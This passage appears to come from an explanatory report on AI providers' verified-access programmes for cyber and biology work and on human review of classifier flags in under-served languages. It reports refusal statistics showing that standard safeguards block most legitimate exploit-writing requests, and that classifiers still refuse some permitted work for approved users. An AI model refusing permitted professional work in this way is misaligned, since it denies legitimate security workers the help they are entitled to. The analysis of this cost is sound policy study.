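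| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real, which helps a company decide what to repair first. Astra can clearly write one, so the 2.4% figure reflects its safeguards rather than its ability. An unverified security worker with a legitimate need would fail to get one almost every time. With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching flaws.

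Some safeguards remain for approved users. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5%, which OpenAI takes as a sign that access stays within the intended defensive work. However, the comparison measures what approved users gain, not how many of the people who pass the checks would misuse the model. OpenAI's application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

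The 92% figure also describes access that Blue customers can't currently get. According to its help page, OpenAI now reduces refusals on Astra only for Daybreak Red, a higher level open to approved organisations. Blue customers get the standard safeguards on Astra and have to switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol for looser ones. OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser version of Astra to them.

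Anthropic takes a similar approach. Its generally available models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and since October verified professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
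| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits at every level. Verification changes which rules apply to a user, but a classifier still has to apply them, so approved users may have permitted work refused or blocked. Anthropic is still reducing these false positives.

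Anthropic and OpenAI have similar programs for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is open to organisations once the company has reviewed both the institution and the intended use.

A verified account is also more valuable to steal, and an employee of a trusted firm can turn malicious. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor approved users, but exempts some organisations. Verification lowers the prior odds of misuse but raises the harm a missed case can do, so under the cost rule verified users don't necessarily need less monitoring.

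### People who cannot get verified

Harmless people can fail these checks. To join Daybreak as an individual, a person must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a compatible hardware key and proof of identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that proving identity includes a government ID check. The requirements exclude a 17-year-old who enters hacking competitions and anyone without accepted documents. A researcher who works under a pseudonym would have to reveal their real name, at least to the provider.

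Individuals who pass still can't reach the higher levels. Anthropic limits independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters (who find flaws for rewards) to Defense access, while exploit development requires Red Team access. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a document from the past year, such as a test report or client reference. These are sensible ways to recognise a real company, but an honest new firm can't meet them.

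Organisations may fail verification for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access. It says the company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

Verification can make things worse for users who remain unverified. If half of specialists and almost no misusers get verified, being unverified becomes evidence of misuse. For the account with 18 flags, this would raise the probability of misuse from 56% to 72%. A provider that used this inference in account reviews would punish people for lacking a hardware key or a registered company. It could avoid much of the harm by counting verification in a user's favour but not counting its absence against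 them, at least where many harmless specialists are ineligible.

These programmes also don't help users whose only disadvantage is their language. A Hindi speaker asking about ordinary homework has no profession to prove, and nobody should have to pass a passport check to get the same error rate as an English speaker.

### Reviewers who speak the language

When a classifier performs poorly in a language, a person who speaks it can often classify texts more accurately. Sabadin and colleagues use an individual native speaker as the standard a classifier should reach. They compared five systems with native speakers in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse at separating hateful texts from similar but harmless ones.

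Even a good reviewer's judgment is limited evidence. Suppose reviewers judged misuse in the example's badly served language as accurately as native speakers judged those texts in Hindi, recognising 92% of real cases and clearing 92% of harmless ones. A flagged conversation in that language has a 0.18% chance of being misuse. If one reviewer also calls it misuse, the chance rises to only about 2%, still too low for a ban under the earlier cost ratios. If a second reviewer agrees, the chance rises to 19%, provided that the two make independent mistakes.

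Reviewers are more useful for clearing people. If a reviewer judges a conversation harmless, the chance of misuse drops to about 0.016%, below the 0.1% at which a fallback was justified. Reviewing each flagged conversation once would clear about 4,600 of the 5,000 wrongly flagged each day. The fallback has usually happened by then, but the provider can still lift any restriction on the account and stop the false flag from counting against the user later.

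At three minutes each, 5,000 flags take 250 hours to review, which is a seven-hour day for about 36 people. With the higher threshold that equalises false-positive rates, the classifier would raise about 500 flags, which four people could review in a day, but it would miss two more cases. The provider can save more review time by sending reviewers only the conversations in which their verdict could change the response.

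Translation software seems to be a cheaper alternative because it lets any reviewer read any conversation, but it can remove slang and soften threats that the reviewer often needs to see. Using a second language model to judge conversations is cheaper still, but in the tests by government AI institutes, one such model's judgments differed from people's in almost a fifth of Japanese cases.

A reviewer who speaks the language may still not know the user's dialect, or may share a prejudice against the people who speak it. Few people can judge both Tamil slang and a virology protocol. In a small language community, the reviewer might also recognise the user, which would compromise the user's privacy.

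Saving money on this work has had serious consequences on social media. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook, that found the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases involved public posts and many failures besides language, but the most exposed communities were those whose languages the moderation systems handled worst.

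Human review costs the most per conversation in languages with little traffic. A language with 10,000 conversations a day and a false-positive rate of 0.5% produces about 50 false flags, which take one reviewer two and a half hours to read. If two people read each flag independently, 40 such languages would need 80 reviewers, although the work would fill only about 29 full-time jobs.
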